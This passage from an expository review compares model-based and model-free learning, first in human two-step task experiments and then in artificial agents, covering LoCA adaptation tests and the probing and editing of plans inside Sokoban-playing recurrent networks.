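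The researchers came to this idea by accident. According to a later essay, also called *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they set out to study habits but found negative effects of reward that neither kind of learning could explain. They concluded that the participants had misunderstood the task, and they rewrote the instructions as a story. In one version, the player is a musician who visits one of two mountains, where genies in lamps may pay a gold coin for a song, and the story gives a reason for the rare transitions. The researchers expected the story to reduce confusion, but were surprised that the evidence of model-free learning disappeared as well.

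The full paper, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, concludes that people with detailed instructions mostly plan, with little if any simple model-free influence. According to the poster, 45 people played one of two story versions, and the median $w$ was 0.76 in one and 0.79 in the other, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 among 206 people tested by Kool and colleagues. Reward still had a small effect in one story version, but this did not look model-free either. Different symbols in that version could have the same meaning, and a win had a similar effect on later choices whether the same symbol or an equivalent one came up next. A model-free learner would have credited only the symbol it had chosen. The hybrid model may also be the wrong way to measure how such people choose. *Active inference and the two-step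 task* reports that a model from active inference, a theory in which agents also choose actions for the information they bring, described both sets of story data better than the hybrid did.

These comparisons were between small groups and people from other experiments, so the result needed a replication. Researchers at the Autonomous University of Madrid preregistered their analysis and then gave the musician story to 59 students, who again looked like hybrids. The students' $w$ was significantly lower than that of the original story group. Excluding students who failed a question about the instructions made no meaningful difference.

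That result counts against the claim that good instructions turn everyone into a pure planner, but it is less clear that habits account for the difference. The planning signature, the interaction between reward and transition, fell significantly. The direct effect of reward, the model-free signature, was not reliably larger than in the original study, and people who plan less consistently could produce the same drop. The Madrid group also tested 59 students with options that stayed in fixed positions on the screen, so each option always required the same movement. These students showed a somewhat larger direct effect of reward, as expected if the effect comes from habits tied to particular movements. The evidence is weak, though (a one-sided p-value of 0.039), and $w$ barely differed between the two groups.

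### What people know about the task

Instructions have an even larger effect when people start with none. In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) gave 67 healthy volunteers a simplified two-step task with circles that lit up on a screen, and told them nothing about how it worked. In the first session of 300 trials, a reward made people much more likely to repeat a choice, and there was no significant sign of planning. By the third session, only 10 of the 67 showed any.

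Yet people had learned something about the transitions. Even in the first session, they pressed the next key after about 399 milliseconds when the transition was common and 514 when it was rare, so they were anticipating where a choice would lead. Most of them did not use this knowledge to choose, though it could have supported planning.

After the third session, the researchers explained the task to some of the volunteers. Among volunteers who had shown no planning, 21 of the 41 who received the explanation began to plan in the next session, compared with 1 of the 16 who did not. The explanation helped people with obsessive-compulsive disorder about as much as it helped healthy volunteers, although those with the disorder had learned less from experience alone. Earlier studies had reported that people with this disorder rely less on planning. Some of that deficit may come from difficulty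 discovering how the task works, which a short explanation can fix.

Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also tested whether their uninstructed volunteers might be planning with incorrect beliefs about the task. They fitted three models of such planners to the choices, and all three fit worse than the standard models. Incorrect beliefs therefore seem a poor explanation of how beginners behave, although three models cannot cover every possible misunderstanding, and such beliefs could still explain some choices by people who have heard a confusing description of the task. Another 42 volunteers played a version with reversing transitions, which Akam and colleagues had suggested as a way to prevent habits from looking like planning. Most of them found it too complex, and explaining it did not produce the usual increase in planning. Making the task complex enough to rule out such habits may therefore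 make it too hard for people to plan.

### Stored predictions in place of planning

Someone who understands the transitions perfectly could still choose without planning, by using a successor representation. This is a table $M$ with one row for each state. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* defines each entry as the discounted number of visits to state $s'$ that the agent expects if it starts in state $s$ and follows its current policy:

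$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}(s_t = s') \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}(s_t = s')$ equals 1 if the agent is in $s'$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Combined with the current rewards, the table gives the value of each state:

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

The agent can learn $M$ much as a Q-learner learns values. Each time it moves from $s$ to $s'$, it nudges the row for $s$ towards one visit to $s$ plus $\gamma$ times the row for $s'$. It changes a row only when it passes through that row's state.

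Suppose an agent moves through two sequences of three states, 1 → 3 → 5 and 2 → 4 → 6. State 5 gives a reward of 10, state 6 gives a reward of 1, and $\gamma$ is 1. Row 1 of the table holds a 1 for states 1, 3 and 5 and a 0 for the rest, so state 1 is worth 10. State 2 is worth 1. The experimenter then swaps the two rewards and starts the agent in states 3 and 4 so that it learns about the change. The agent updates $R$, and the same row 1 now gives the correct value of 1 for state 1.

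If the experimenter swaps the routes instead, state 3 leads to 6 and state 4 leads to 5. The agent again starts in states 3 and 4 and corrects rows 3 and 4. But it never passes through state 1, so row 1 still predicts a visit to state 5 and the agent still values state 1 at 10. A planner stores single steps and chains them when needed, so it combines the old step from 1 to 3 with the new step from 3 to 6 and gets the right answer, 1.

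In the 2017 study by Momennejad and colleagues, people coped better with changed rewards than with changed routes. In the first of its two experiments, 58 people each played 20 games. In each game, they watched sequences like these, saw a change that began from the middle states, and then rated which starting state they preferred. A change of route still had a large effect compared with games in which nothing changed. People also took longer to answer after such a change, which would make sense if they were doing some extra planning.

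Momennejad and colleagues tested whether people are simply worse at learning about routes than about rewards, using an online experiment in which people chose their own way through the rooms of a castle. The first room led to two middle rooms, and each of these led to two rooms with rewards. In the new condition, a large reward appeared in a room that people had previously avoided, which changed the best turn in one of the middle rooms. The old successor representation would still predict the old turn, so it would miss the new reward when valuing the choice in the first room. People did worse here than when a change in rewards left the best turn the same, and about as badly as when the routes changed. Slow learning about routes cannot explain this result, because only a reward had changed.

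| Strategy | Rewards change | Routes change | New reward changes the best turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free values | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Successor representation | Adjusts | Fails | Fails |
| Planning | Adjusts | Adjusts | Adjusts |
| People in the castle | Adjusted most often | Adjusted less often | Adjusted less often |

A mixture of planning and stored predictions fitted the results best. A mixture of planning and model-free values could not explain them, because neither strategy distinguishes between the three kinds of change. Momennejad and colleagues also pointed out that a planner and a successor representation make the same predictions in the two-step task. A high $w$ is therefore compatible with stored predictions and very little planning.

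### Does the habit side learn values?

The model-free side of the theory also claims that people keep a value for each action and correct it a little after each outcome. Anne Collins disputed this in *A habit and working memory model* (2025), first circulated as a preprint called *RL or not RL?*. Collins reanalysed seven datasets with hundreds of participants and found that two other processes explained the learning better. *RL Debates 5* (2025), Sensorimotor AI's summary of a talk by Collins, describes one as working memory, which is fast and takes account of outcomes but has limited capacity, and the other as a slower habit process that ignores outcomes.

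A habit process that ignores outcomes can still help a person learn when it works alongside working memory. Suppose someone has to find out which of three keys goes with each of several pictures. Working memory finds the right key for a picture within a few tries, and the person then presses it nearly every time. The habit process strengthens whatever response the person makes to that picture, whether or not it is rewarded, so it comes to favour the right key too. In Collins's simulations, the two processes together behaved much like an agent that learns values, so researchers who leave working memory out of their analysis will mistake this combination for value learning.

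This argument covers simple tasks in which people learn which action to take in a given situation. It doesn't rule out value learning in other tasks, such as those with too much to remember or those learned over weeks. But it does weaken the inference that a rat that keeps pressing the lever for a devalued pellet must have stored a value for pressing. A rat that repeats whatever it has often done would also keep pressing. The devaluation experiments show that the rat isn't acting on the food's current value, but they don't show what it is acting on instead.

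Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues, including Nathaniel Daw, who led the original two-step study, tested the same claim in another way in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026). In their experiment, 862 people chose repeatedly among four options whose rewards drifted over time between 1 and 100 points. The team's best conventional model updated a value for each option, let the values of unchosen options fade and allowed for a tendency to repeat or switch regardless of reward. Trained on some participants and tested on others, it predicted 60.6% of choices, compared with 25% for guessing. A general-purpose recurrent neural network, which can carry a detailed memory from one trial to the next, predicted 68.3%.

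To find out what the conventional model lacked, Eckstein and colleagues replaced its parts one at a time with small neural networks that could learn any formula from the data. Replacing the formula for updating values raised the accuracy only to 60.8%, and the formula the network learned was close to the conventional one. Letting the update depend on the values of the other options raised it to 65.4%. Storing past rewards and actions in a separate memory, instead of relying on the current values to carry that information, raised it to 68.3%, as good as the unrestricted network.

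This last model computes an option's value directly from the latest reward, without building on the option's previous value. Its memory of earlier rewards determines how strongly a high or low reward counts. Participants were more likely to stay with an option if its reward had just gone up than if it had just gone down. The model also reproduced this pattern, whereas the simpler value models produced the opposite one.

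The model still learns incrementally, in that parts of its memory change gradually with each reward, some over a few trials and others over many. The evidence counts against a single running value per action, which is the form $Q_{\text{MF}}$ takes in the two-step analysis. Because these four options led only to points, the experiment does not measure how much people plan.

### Components, and what remains of two systems

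*Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (Collins and Cockburn, 2020) had already argued that researchers should study the computations that make up behaviour instead of sorting it into two kinds. Planning alone requires an agent to identify its goal, find a path to it in its model and act on the result, and failure at any of these steps can make the agent look model-free. A person who keeps choosing a devalued food might have a poor model of where actions lead, might have lost track of the goal, or might be acting from habit. A drug or a distraction that lowers $w$ could affect any of these, so saying that it "reduces model-based control" explains little about what changed.

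Other components belong to both systems. A planner and a model-free learner both need to judge how good an outcome is, and both need a rule for when to explore. Both also need to decide what counts as the current state, which textbook algorithms take as given. Reward-as-cue shows how much can depend on this, because it uses an ordinary model-free update and gets its apparent foresight entirely from including the last outcome in its state. Collins and Cockburn recommend experiments that vary one component at a time. Varying how much people have to remember, for example, had helped to separate working memory from slower learning. (In 2020 they still credited part of that slower learning to model-free values, which Collins's later analysis dispensed with.)

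Defenders of the two-system account can answer some of these objections well. The two-step task was never the theory's only evidence, and lesion studies in rats still point to two separate processes. Akam and colleagues themselves consider habits disguised as planning unlikely in people who have done 200 trials and know the rules. One brain-imaging experiment also provides some direct evidence that people look ahead. The paths to reward ran through pictures of recognisable categories, and people whose choices looked model-based showed brain activity related to the upcoming pictures as they chose.

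Defenders can also drop the idea that the two systems compete. In *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*, Gershman, Markman and Otto describe the systems as cooperating, with the model-based system training the model-free one by replaying experience. Daw and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement to explain their brain scans. But if the model-free system's cached values already reflect a model, it no longer behaves like the simple learner that the two-step analysis assumes, and $w$ stops measuring how much each system contributes.

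Dopamine provides better evidence for cached values than choices do. Besides the recordings that resemble a prediction error, Collins and Cockburn cite experiments in which stimulating dopamine cells was enough to make animals start seeking reward in response to a cue. They accept that the brain probably has a process that learns cached values, but suspect that this process is fairly slow. When people learn a task within an hour, Collins and Cockburn suspect that memory is responsible for much of the fast learning that researchers attribute to this process.

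## How a training algorithm can differ from the behaviour it produces

Neuroscientists have to infer which algorithm a brain uses from choices and recordings, but anyone with an artificial agent's code can read its training algorithm. Even then, it can be hard to say whether the agent is model-based or model-free, because researchers draw the line between the two classes of algorithm in several places, and an agent trained with one class can behave like an agent trained with the other.

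### What makes an algorithm model-free

An algorithm is usually called model-based if it builds an explicit model of the environment and model-free if it does not, though this definition is informal. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) add in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that model-free algorithms often need less memory because they store no model.

In 2006 Strehl and colleagues defined an algorithm as model-free if its memory use grows more slowly than $|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|$, the number of states squared times the number of actions. A full transition table has that many entries, one for every combination of state, action and next state. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, the transition table has 4 million entries, while a Q-table has 4,000. The criterion works well for tables, but it is hard to apply to a network that takes in camera images and generalizes between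 them.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, define the class by what an algorithm can see. They start with a set $\mathcal{G}$ of candidate functions, for example all the Q-functions that the learner considers possible. For each state $x$ they list the numbers that every candidate assigns to every action there:

$$\Phi_{\mathcal{G}}(x) = \big[\,g(x,a)\,\big]_{g \in \mathcal{G},\ a \in \mathcal{A}}$$

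An algorithm is model-free if it uses only the list of values that the candidates give a state, and never the state itself. If every candidate gives two states the same values, a model-free algorithm cannot distinguish them, however different they look. Q-learning is model-free by this definition because its updates only compare values. Policy gradient methods are too, because a learner can work out the gradient by comparing candidates that differ slightly.

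Using this definition, Sun and colleagues proved that model-based methods sometimes need exponentially less data. Their example works like a combination lock. The agent makes a series of choices, each $-1$ or $+1$, and only one secret sequence earns a reward. At the end, the environment displays the agent's sequence with a 2 in place of every wrong choice. A learner that sees this display and knows that each position changes independently of the others needs only one failed attempt to find the secret sequence, because it can reverse the choices marked with a 2.

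A model-free learner has no access to the marks. Its candidates are the optimal Q-functions for all the possible secret sequences, and they all assign a value of 0 to any final display that contains a 2. A failed attempt therefore shows that the sequence was wrong, but not which choices were wrong. With 20 choices, there are 1,048,576 sequences to search.

The comparison favours the model-based learner in assuming that the true model is among its candidates, which can be a much stronger assumption than having the true Q-function among them. The result also depends on the choice of candidates. Sun and colleagues added Q-functions for invented rewards, such as a reward for having no 2 in the third position. The values of these functions reveal the display digit by digit. A learner that still counts as model-free can then open the lock after a small, fixed number of attempts.

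In the tabular case, the definition excludes nothing. A table can hold any Q-function, so the candidates include a function for each state that equals 1 in that state and 0 in all others. The learner can identify its state by checking which of these functions equals 1, so even a planner with a complete transition table would qualify as model-free. A large neural network can also express many value functions, so the theorem gives no general reason to think that model-free training keeps information about how the environment works from reaching the network.

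A smaller difference in data efficiency remains in tabular problems. According to Chen and colleagues, model-based algorithms achieve the best possible efficiency whether the data come from a simulator, live interaction or a fixed dataset, while standard Q-learning does not in some cases. Nobody yet knows whether a model-free method can match them in all three settings and still use less memory.

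### Replay buffers, Dyna and MuZero

Many deep reinforcement learning agents described as model-free keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that they train on repeatedly. Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the buffer as a simple model. It records what followed each action the agent took, and it is essentially perfectly accurate within that experience. By the memory criterion, a Q-learner with a long enough buffer would no longer be model-free.

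Dyna replaces the replay buffer with a learned model, which can also predict the results of actions the agent never tried. This is an advantage only if the model generalizes. Young and colleagues cite an earlier proof that one form of replay with linear value functions is exactly equivalent to a linear version of Dyna, although the first is labelled model-free and the second model-based.

The more recent agents PlaNet and Dreamer both learn a model from images but use it at different times. PlaNet uses its model to search through possible actions each time it acts. Dreamer, like Dyna, uses its model to train a policy on imagined experience, then follows that policy without searching when it acts.

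MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and Atari games, plans when it acts. Its model is trained to predict only the rewards, values and likely moves that the search uses, and does not have to predict the next board or image. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, analyses a simplified version that predicts only rewards. Training starts from a recorded state, feeds the model the actions the agent took next, and compares the predicted rewards with the real ones. It does not check whether the states the model generates along the way are correct.

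When outcomes are partly random, this method can favour a wrong model. Suppose the first move leads to room A or room C with equal probability. In A, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0, and in C the rewards are reversed. The true model samples a room at random, so its room differs from the real one half the time, and its average squared error in predicting reward is 0.5. A false model in which the agent always arrives in a third room, where either direction gives 0.5, has an error of only 0.25. Training therefore favours the false model, which undervalues the best policy. An agent that checks which room it is in and takes the rewarded direction gets 1 every time, but the false model predicts 0.5.

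Jiang also shows that in environments with no randomness, the method can need exponentially more data than one that learns to predict states. These are worst cases, and MuZero had the best results on the Atari games when it appeared. But Young and colleagues doubt that MuZero gets the full benefit of having a model, citing experiments in which extra prediction tasks let it learn from less data.

### When a learned model generalizes better than learned values

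A value function can generalize to new situations too, so it is not obvious why learning a model first should help. Young and colleagues answer with a theorem about deterministic environments with known rewards. Take a set of recorded transitions $D$. Let $H_M(D)$ contain the optimal value functions of all the models that fit the data. Let $H_B(D)$ contain all the candidate value functions that have no prediction error on the data, which are the functions Q-learning could settle on. Then

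$$H_M(D) \subseteq H_B(D)$$

so learning a model first never leaves more possibilities open, and sometimes leaves fewer. For tables the two sets are equal.

The proof includes an example with two switches. The agent has two moves and earns 1 if both switches are on at the end. One action flips the first switch, another flips the second, and a third does nothing. The learner does not know what the actions do, but it does know that neither switch affects the other. Its data include each action taken once with both switches off and once with both on, always as the first move.

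These six observations show what every action does to each switch, so only one model fits. In that model, an agent starting with both switches off can flip one and then the other, so flipping the first switch is worth 1. A Q-learner could settle on a function that assigns 0 to everything except collecting the final reward. None of the six moves earned anything, and each led to a state that this function also values at 0, so the learner finds no error to correct. The function would be right in a world where every action turned both switches off. The observations rule out that world, but a learner that checks only values cannot detect this.

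Young and colleagues then tested neural networks in mazes of nine cells. All their agents learned Q-values with the same algorithm, but one trained on recorded transitions while the others trained on transitions generated by a learned model, either one step or ten steps at a time. The recordings covered every move in mazes with one wall, and included varying amounts of data from the two-wall mazes used for testing. An agent succeeded if most of its 30 training runs produced the right choice in every cell.

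| Recorded moves from the test mazes | Recorded transitions only | One-step imagination | Ten-step imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| All moves | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moves along the path to the goal | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moves from the farthest cell | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The model-free agent failed on the second row because it generalized from one-wall mazes. In one cell of a test maze the agent has to go right, but in every one-wall maze it is better to go up from that cell. The models had learned a more local rule: an agent moves into an empty cell and stops at a wall. This rule also holds in mazes with two walls.

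In the last row, a model did not help because the imagined journeys all began in recorded states, so none took place in the test mazes. Young and colleagues note that planning with the model when the agent chooses an action would help here. Whether an agent generalizes can therefore depend on when it uses its model as well as on what the model has learned.

Larger experiments, in which the agents gathered their own data, gave similar results. In randomly generated mazes and a puzzle with buttons, agents with a suitable model beat agents with only a replay buffer once the tasks became complex enough. The simplest model had a bigger advantage when data were scarce. In an open grid with no structure to learn, the same model did worse than the buffer as the grid grew. The benefit of a model evidently depends on whether it captures regularities in the environment.

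A model-based agent can perform well even when its model is inaccurate. In a task called PanFlute, the agent earns a reward only when signals reach the ends of all the pipes at once. With nine pipes, random play has about a 1 in 387 million chance of choosing the necessary sequence. Some agents with learned models did better than an agent with a perfect model. The learned models wrongly predicted some reward when only some of the pipes were active, and these errors guided the agents toward activating all of them. The most useful models were only partly trained.

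### Model-free training and planner-like choices

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind reported one of the clearest mismatches between a training algorithm and the resulting behaviour. They trained a recurrent neural network with advantage actor-critic, a standard model-free algorithm. This policy gradient method also learns a value function, which it uses to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. The network's inputs included its last action and the reward that followed, and it could remember both from one step to the next.

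Wang and colleagues trained the network on many short episodes of related tasks, resetting its activity before each one. The training algorithm slowly adjusted the network's weights, the strengths of its connections, to earn more reward over whole episodes. To do well, the network had to find out during each episode which choices currently earned reward. After training, the researchers froze the weights, and the network still learned within new episodes, entirely through changes in its activity.

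The learned procedure could be quite different from the algorithm that produced it. In one task with 11 options, nine options gave a reward of 1 and one gave 5. The last gave at most 1, but the amount showed which option gave 5. On the first trial, this informative option gave 0.55 on average, while a random choice among the others gave 1.4. The network learned to choose the informative option first and then the option that gave 5 on each of the four remaining trials.

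In Wang and colleagues' version of the two-step task, each first choice led to its usual second state 75% of the time. One second state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the better state changed at random between episodes. The trained network showed the same pattern as a full planner. Without the reward input, its performance fell to chance.

Wang and colleagues noted that other interpretations were possible and cited the simulations by Akam and colleagues, in which habits looked like planning. The concern is serious here because the transition probabilities never changed, so training could have produced fixed rules like those of the reward-as-cue agent. With this task's probabilities, after a win such a rule makes the choice that is rewarded 66% of the time, against 34% for the other choice. Reversing the transitions, as Akam and colleagues suggested, would distinguish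 these rules from planning.

The experiment shows that "model-free" poorly described how the finished network learned. A simple Q-learner would have repeated a choice that led to a reward through a rare transition, and this network did not. Its choices in this task cannot show whether it planned, because that depends on what happens inside the network.

### The LoCA test

Model-based training can also produce agents that fail to behave like planners. In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) drew on the two-step task to design a revaluation test for artificial agents. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. An episode can end in either of two places, T1 and T2. During the first phase, T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives a reward of 2, so from most positions the agent should head for T1.

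In the second phase, the reward at T1 is only 1. The agent starts every episode close to T1, in a zone that it cannot leave, so it observes the new reward but nothing outside that zone. In the third phase, it can start anywhere again. A good planner should go to T2 from the first episode of that phase, because it has learned the new reward and retains what it learned earlier about how to reach T2.

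The researchers paused training at regular intervals in the third phase and measured the fraction $f_i$ of test episodes in which the agent reached T2 in time. The LoCA regret adds up the shortfalls:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between tests. An agent that fails every test for 5,000 steps and then passes all of them has a regret of about 5,000. In a small grid world, a planner with a table for a model had a regret of 0, even when the researchers made it learn its model ten times more slowly. Q-learning had a regret of 39,520.

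Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They compared it with Sarsa(λ), a simple model-free method that credits each outcome to a series of earlier actions. Across six settings, MuZero's regret ranged from 2,240 to 6,120, which was always better than Sarsa(λ)'s best of 7,300 but never close to 0. They also tried PlaNet, but could not score it because it failed to learn the original task.

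In this test, as in the castle experiment by Momennejad and colleagues, the new reward changes the best route. That makes it harder than a test that changes only the reward, because a successor representation learned under the old policy would also have trouble with it.

### Why agents with models failed to adapt

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, argued that the size of an agent's regret is weak evidence of whether it plans. Once an agent can explore everywhere again, almost any learning method will eventually find T2, and better exploration or generalization can speed this up without any planning. On this view, MuZero's lower score does not show that it was close to being a planner. Wan and colleagues replaced the score with a pass-fail test. An agent passes if, while still confined near T1, it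 develops a policy that would do nearly as well as possible from any starting point.

Wan and colleagues first compared three simple model-based agents in a grid world. All three learned the original task equally well, but only one passed the test. It used its model to update the value of a randomly chosen state at each step, so what it learned about T1 could change values across the whole grid. An otherwise identical agent updated only the state it was in, so while it was confined near T1, it never revised the values anywhere else. Wan and colleagues think a similar limitation partly explains MuZero's result, because MuZero also trains its values only on states it has visited.

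The remaining agent used a model that predicted two steps ahead. Such predictions depend on what the agent will do at the second step, so they still reflected its old policy of going to T1. Van Seijen and colleagues had found the same problem in their grid world, where the regret was 1,680 with a one-step model, 24,870 with a two-step model and 34,770 with a five-step model. They suspected that MuZero also depended on its old policy, but neither team tested these explanations by altering MuZero.

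An agent that partly adapts can do worse than one that does not adapt at all. During the second phase, Sarsa(λ) kept going to T1 and collecting a reward of 1, while the two model-based agents that failed mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing.

Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, a later version of Dreamer, on a simulated arm that had to reach one of two targets. Both failed, and their models' predictions showed why. When the agents kept their old replay data, outdated records of the high reward at T1 outweighed the new ones, and the models kept overestimating that reward. When the researchers cleared the old data, the models learned the new reward but forgot the rewards everywhere else. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it is common in neural networks that train only on new data.

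A modified version of linear Dyna did pass the test on Mountain Car. Because its features were simple, learning in one region did not disturb its predictions in another. A version with neural networks failed even with its best settings. Passing therefore required an accurate model of the whole environment and a way to update the policy when the model changed, and an agent can be model-based without having either.

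### Repairs and newer tests

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) is one of two later projects that dealt with the conflict between outdated data and forgetting. It explains that ordinary training leaves the problem unsolved because an agent can master a single task with a model that is accurate only along its usual route. After a change, the best route may run through places where the model is poor. The paper's buffer deletes the oldest record *near* each new one, rather than the oldest overall as an ordinary buffer does. New experience at T1 then replaces the outdated rewards there, and the records of T2 survive. With this buffer, a neural version of Dyna adapted effectively, and PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted substantially better than before.

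Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave the agent separate models for different regions of the environment. When a reward looks abnormal, the agent clears the old data for that region and retrains only the model that covers it. The method also helped PlaNet and Dreamer adapt. However, it uses rewards to divide the environment, which suits a test with two clearly different rewards but may be harder elsewhere.

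Alver and colleagues also made the test harder. In LoCA1, the rewards vary randomly around their averages. LoCA2 adds a change in the transitions in the second phase, when the area around T1 becomes slippery and the agent slips there 20% of the time. Both versions still confine the change to one small area.

More recent work mostly studies agents that can gather new experience throughout a changed environment. The agent in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) builds on DreamerV3 and monitors its prediction errors. When they suggest that the environment has changed, it discards old replay data and retrains its model. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a small robot car that took about 10,000 steps to adjust to a single change in its dynamics and about 40,000 to move from simulation to the real world.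 The researchers left changes in reward for future work. These agents recover by relearning, which a revaluation test tries to exclude.

*Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Palafox and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) trains a second network to produce small corrections to the world model from a few observed transitions. With only seconds of new data, the system adapted to changes in dynamics, in the robot's body and in reward. It could adapt this quickly because it had trained on many environments from the same family. Wang and colleagues' network, which had no designed model, also adapted quickly after training on many variants of its task. For both systems, the range of changes they met in training may be a better guide to which new changes they can handle than whether their training algorithm was model-based or model-free.

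## Planning inside networks trained without a model

The choices of Wang and colleagues' network were not enough to show whether it planned, but other researchers have looked inside networks trained by model-free algorithms. They search a network's internal activity for signs of a plan, then edit that activity and check whether the agent follows the edited plan. Much of this work uses agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

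### An agent that behaved like a planner

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto targets. The standard research levels have an 8 × 8 floor, four boxes and four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the next square is free, but the player cannot pull boxes. A box in a corner is stuck for good, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Even a box on a target can block the way for the others.

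Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on this game with a model-free actor-critic algorithm. The network, called a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has no component designed to predict the next board. In its best version, three layers each store a set of numbers for every square. The network updates a square's numbers using those of the neighbouring squares and a summary of the whole board. It runs through all three layers three times before each move, and it keeps the numbers for the next move, so it can continue an earlier computation.

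Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects. They asked how to describe a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly, and looked for three signs: an agent that plans should cope with new layouts, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time.

The network showed all three. It solved 99% of test levels after a billion steps of training, while an agent built around an explicit model solved 84%. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven, compared with a reported 34% for the agent with the explicit model. When trained on only 10,000 levels, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on the training levels. When the researchers tested the effect of extra time by making it stand still for a few steps at the start of each level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. An ordinary recurrent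 network, which does not store its memory square by square, did not improve.

These results are hard to explain by memorized moves, but they are compatible with a large set of heuristics that the network applies repeatedly, correcting its initial estimate a little each time.

### Reading a plan from the network

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for saying that a model-free network plans. The network must form plans, which are sequences of possible future actions; it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences; and the plans must influence what it does. The conditions do not specify how the network makes its predictions, so it does not need an explicit model to meet them.

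The researchers trained their own DRC agent and had to guess what form a plan would take inside it. Since the network stores separate numbers for each square, they looked for a plan divided up by square, using two concepts:

- **Agent approach direction** is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, or "never" if it will not step there again.
- **Box push direction** is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never".

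Suppose a box is three squares to the left of a target and the agent will push it straight there. The box push direction is "right" for the box's square and the next two, and "never" for the target. Researchers can label the squares only after the level ends, because the labels describe what the agent goes on to do.

Bush and colleagues then trained probes to predict these labels from the network's activity. A probe is a small classifier, and theirs were linear. Write $g$ for the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a square. The probe has a list of 32 weights $w_k$ for each of the five possible labels, and computes a score

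$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

for each label by multiplying the two lists together, number by number, and adding up the results. The label with the highest score is the probe's prediction.

A probe's success doesn't by itself show that the network contains a plan, because a classifier trained on enough examples could learn that boxes to the left of targets usually move right. The probes had only 160 weights, which limits what they can learn. Bush and colleagues also tested probes that were given the board instead of the network's activity, and these did far worse.

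The comparison also showed that the network stores the information about each square in its activations for that square. Adding the eight surrounding squares to a probe's input greatly improved the probes trained on the board but barely improved those trained on the network's activations, because the network had already gathered the relevant information from elsewhere on the board.

Most of the predicted directions, drawn as arrows, joined up into routes from boxes to targets. Several routes could grow at once while the network computed. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target until the two parts met. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and it is often more efficient than searching from one end.

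The second condition, evaluation, had the weakest support. In some examples, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. In others, it changed which box would go to which target. These examples suggest that the network evaluates its plans, but Bush and colleagues presented them as qualitative evidence. A network could also revise a route without comparing the outcomes of different routes.

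### Editing the plan

A probe can read information that the network never uses. To test whether the plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues added a label's weights to the network's activity at a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

This raises the probe's score for that label by $w_k \cdot w_k$, which is always positive. If the network uses the same information as the probe, it should act as if the label were true.

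The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" to squares along the short route, and the weights for one direction at the start of the long route. They counted the edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The routes were paths for the agent in one set of levels and paths for a box in the other. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 original designs.

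As a control, they repeated the edits with random weights of a similar overall size. The table gives the percentage of levels in which the edit succeeded, averaged over five trained or random probes.

| Layer edited | Agent routes, trained probe | Agent routes, random weights | Box routes, trained probe | Box routes, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
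| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from one set of weights to another, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points for agent routes. Disturbing the activity on the short route may sometimes be enough to send the agent the other way. The clearest result is therefore for box routes in the third layer, where random edits almost never worked and the trained ones worked four times out of five. The researchers specified only the beginning of the long route, and in the examples they show, the network filled in the rest of the plan.

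These levels were simple and made by hand. Working at the same time, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested similar probes on their own DRC agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, using hard levels and 24,000 data points. Each of their edits was the smallest change needed to raise the probe's score for a chosen direction above a set threshold.

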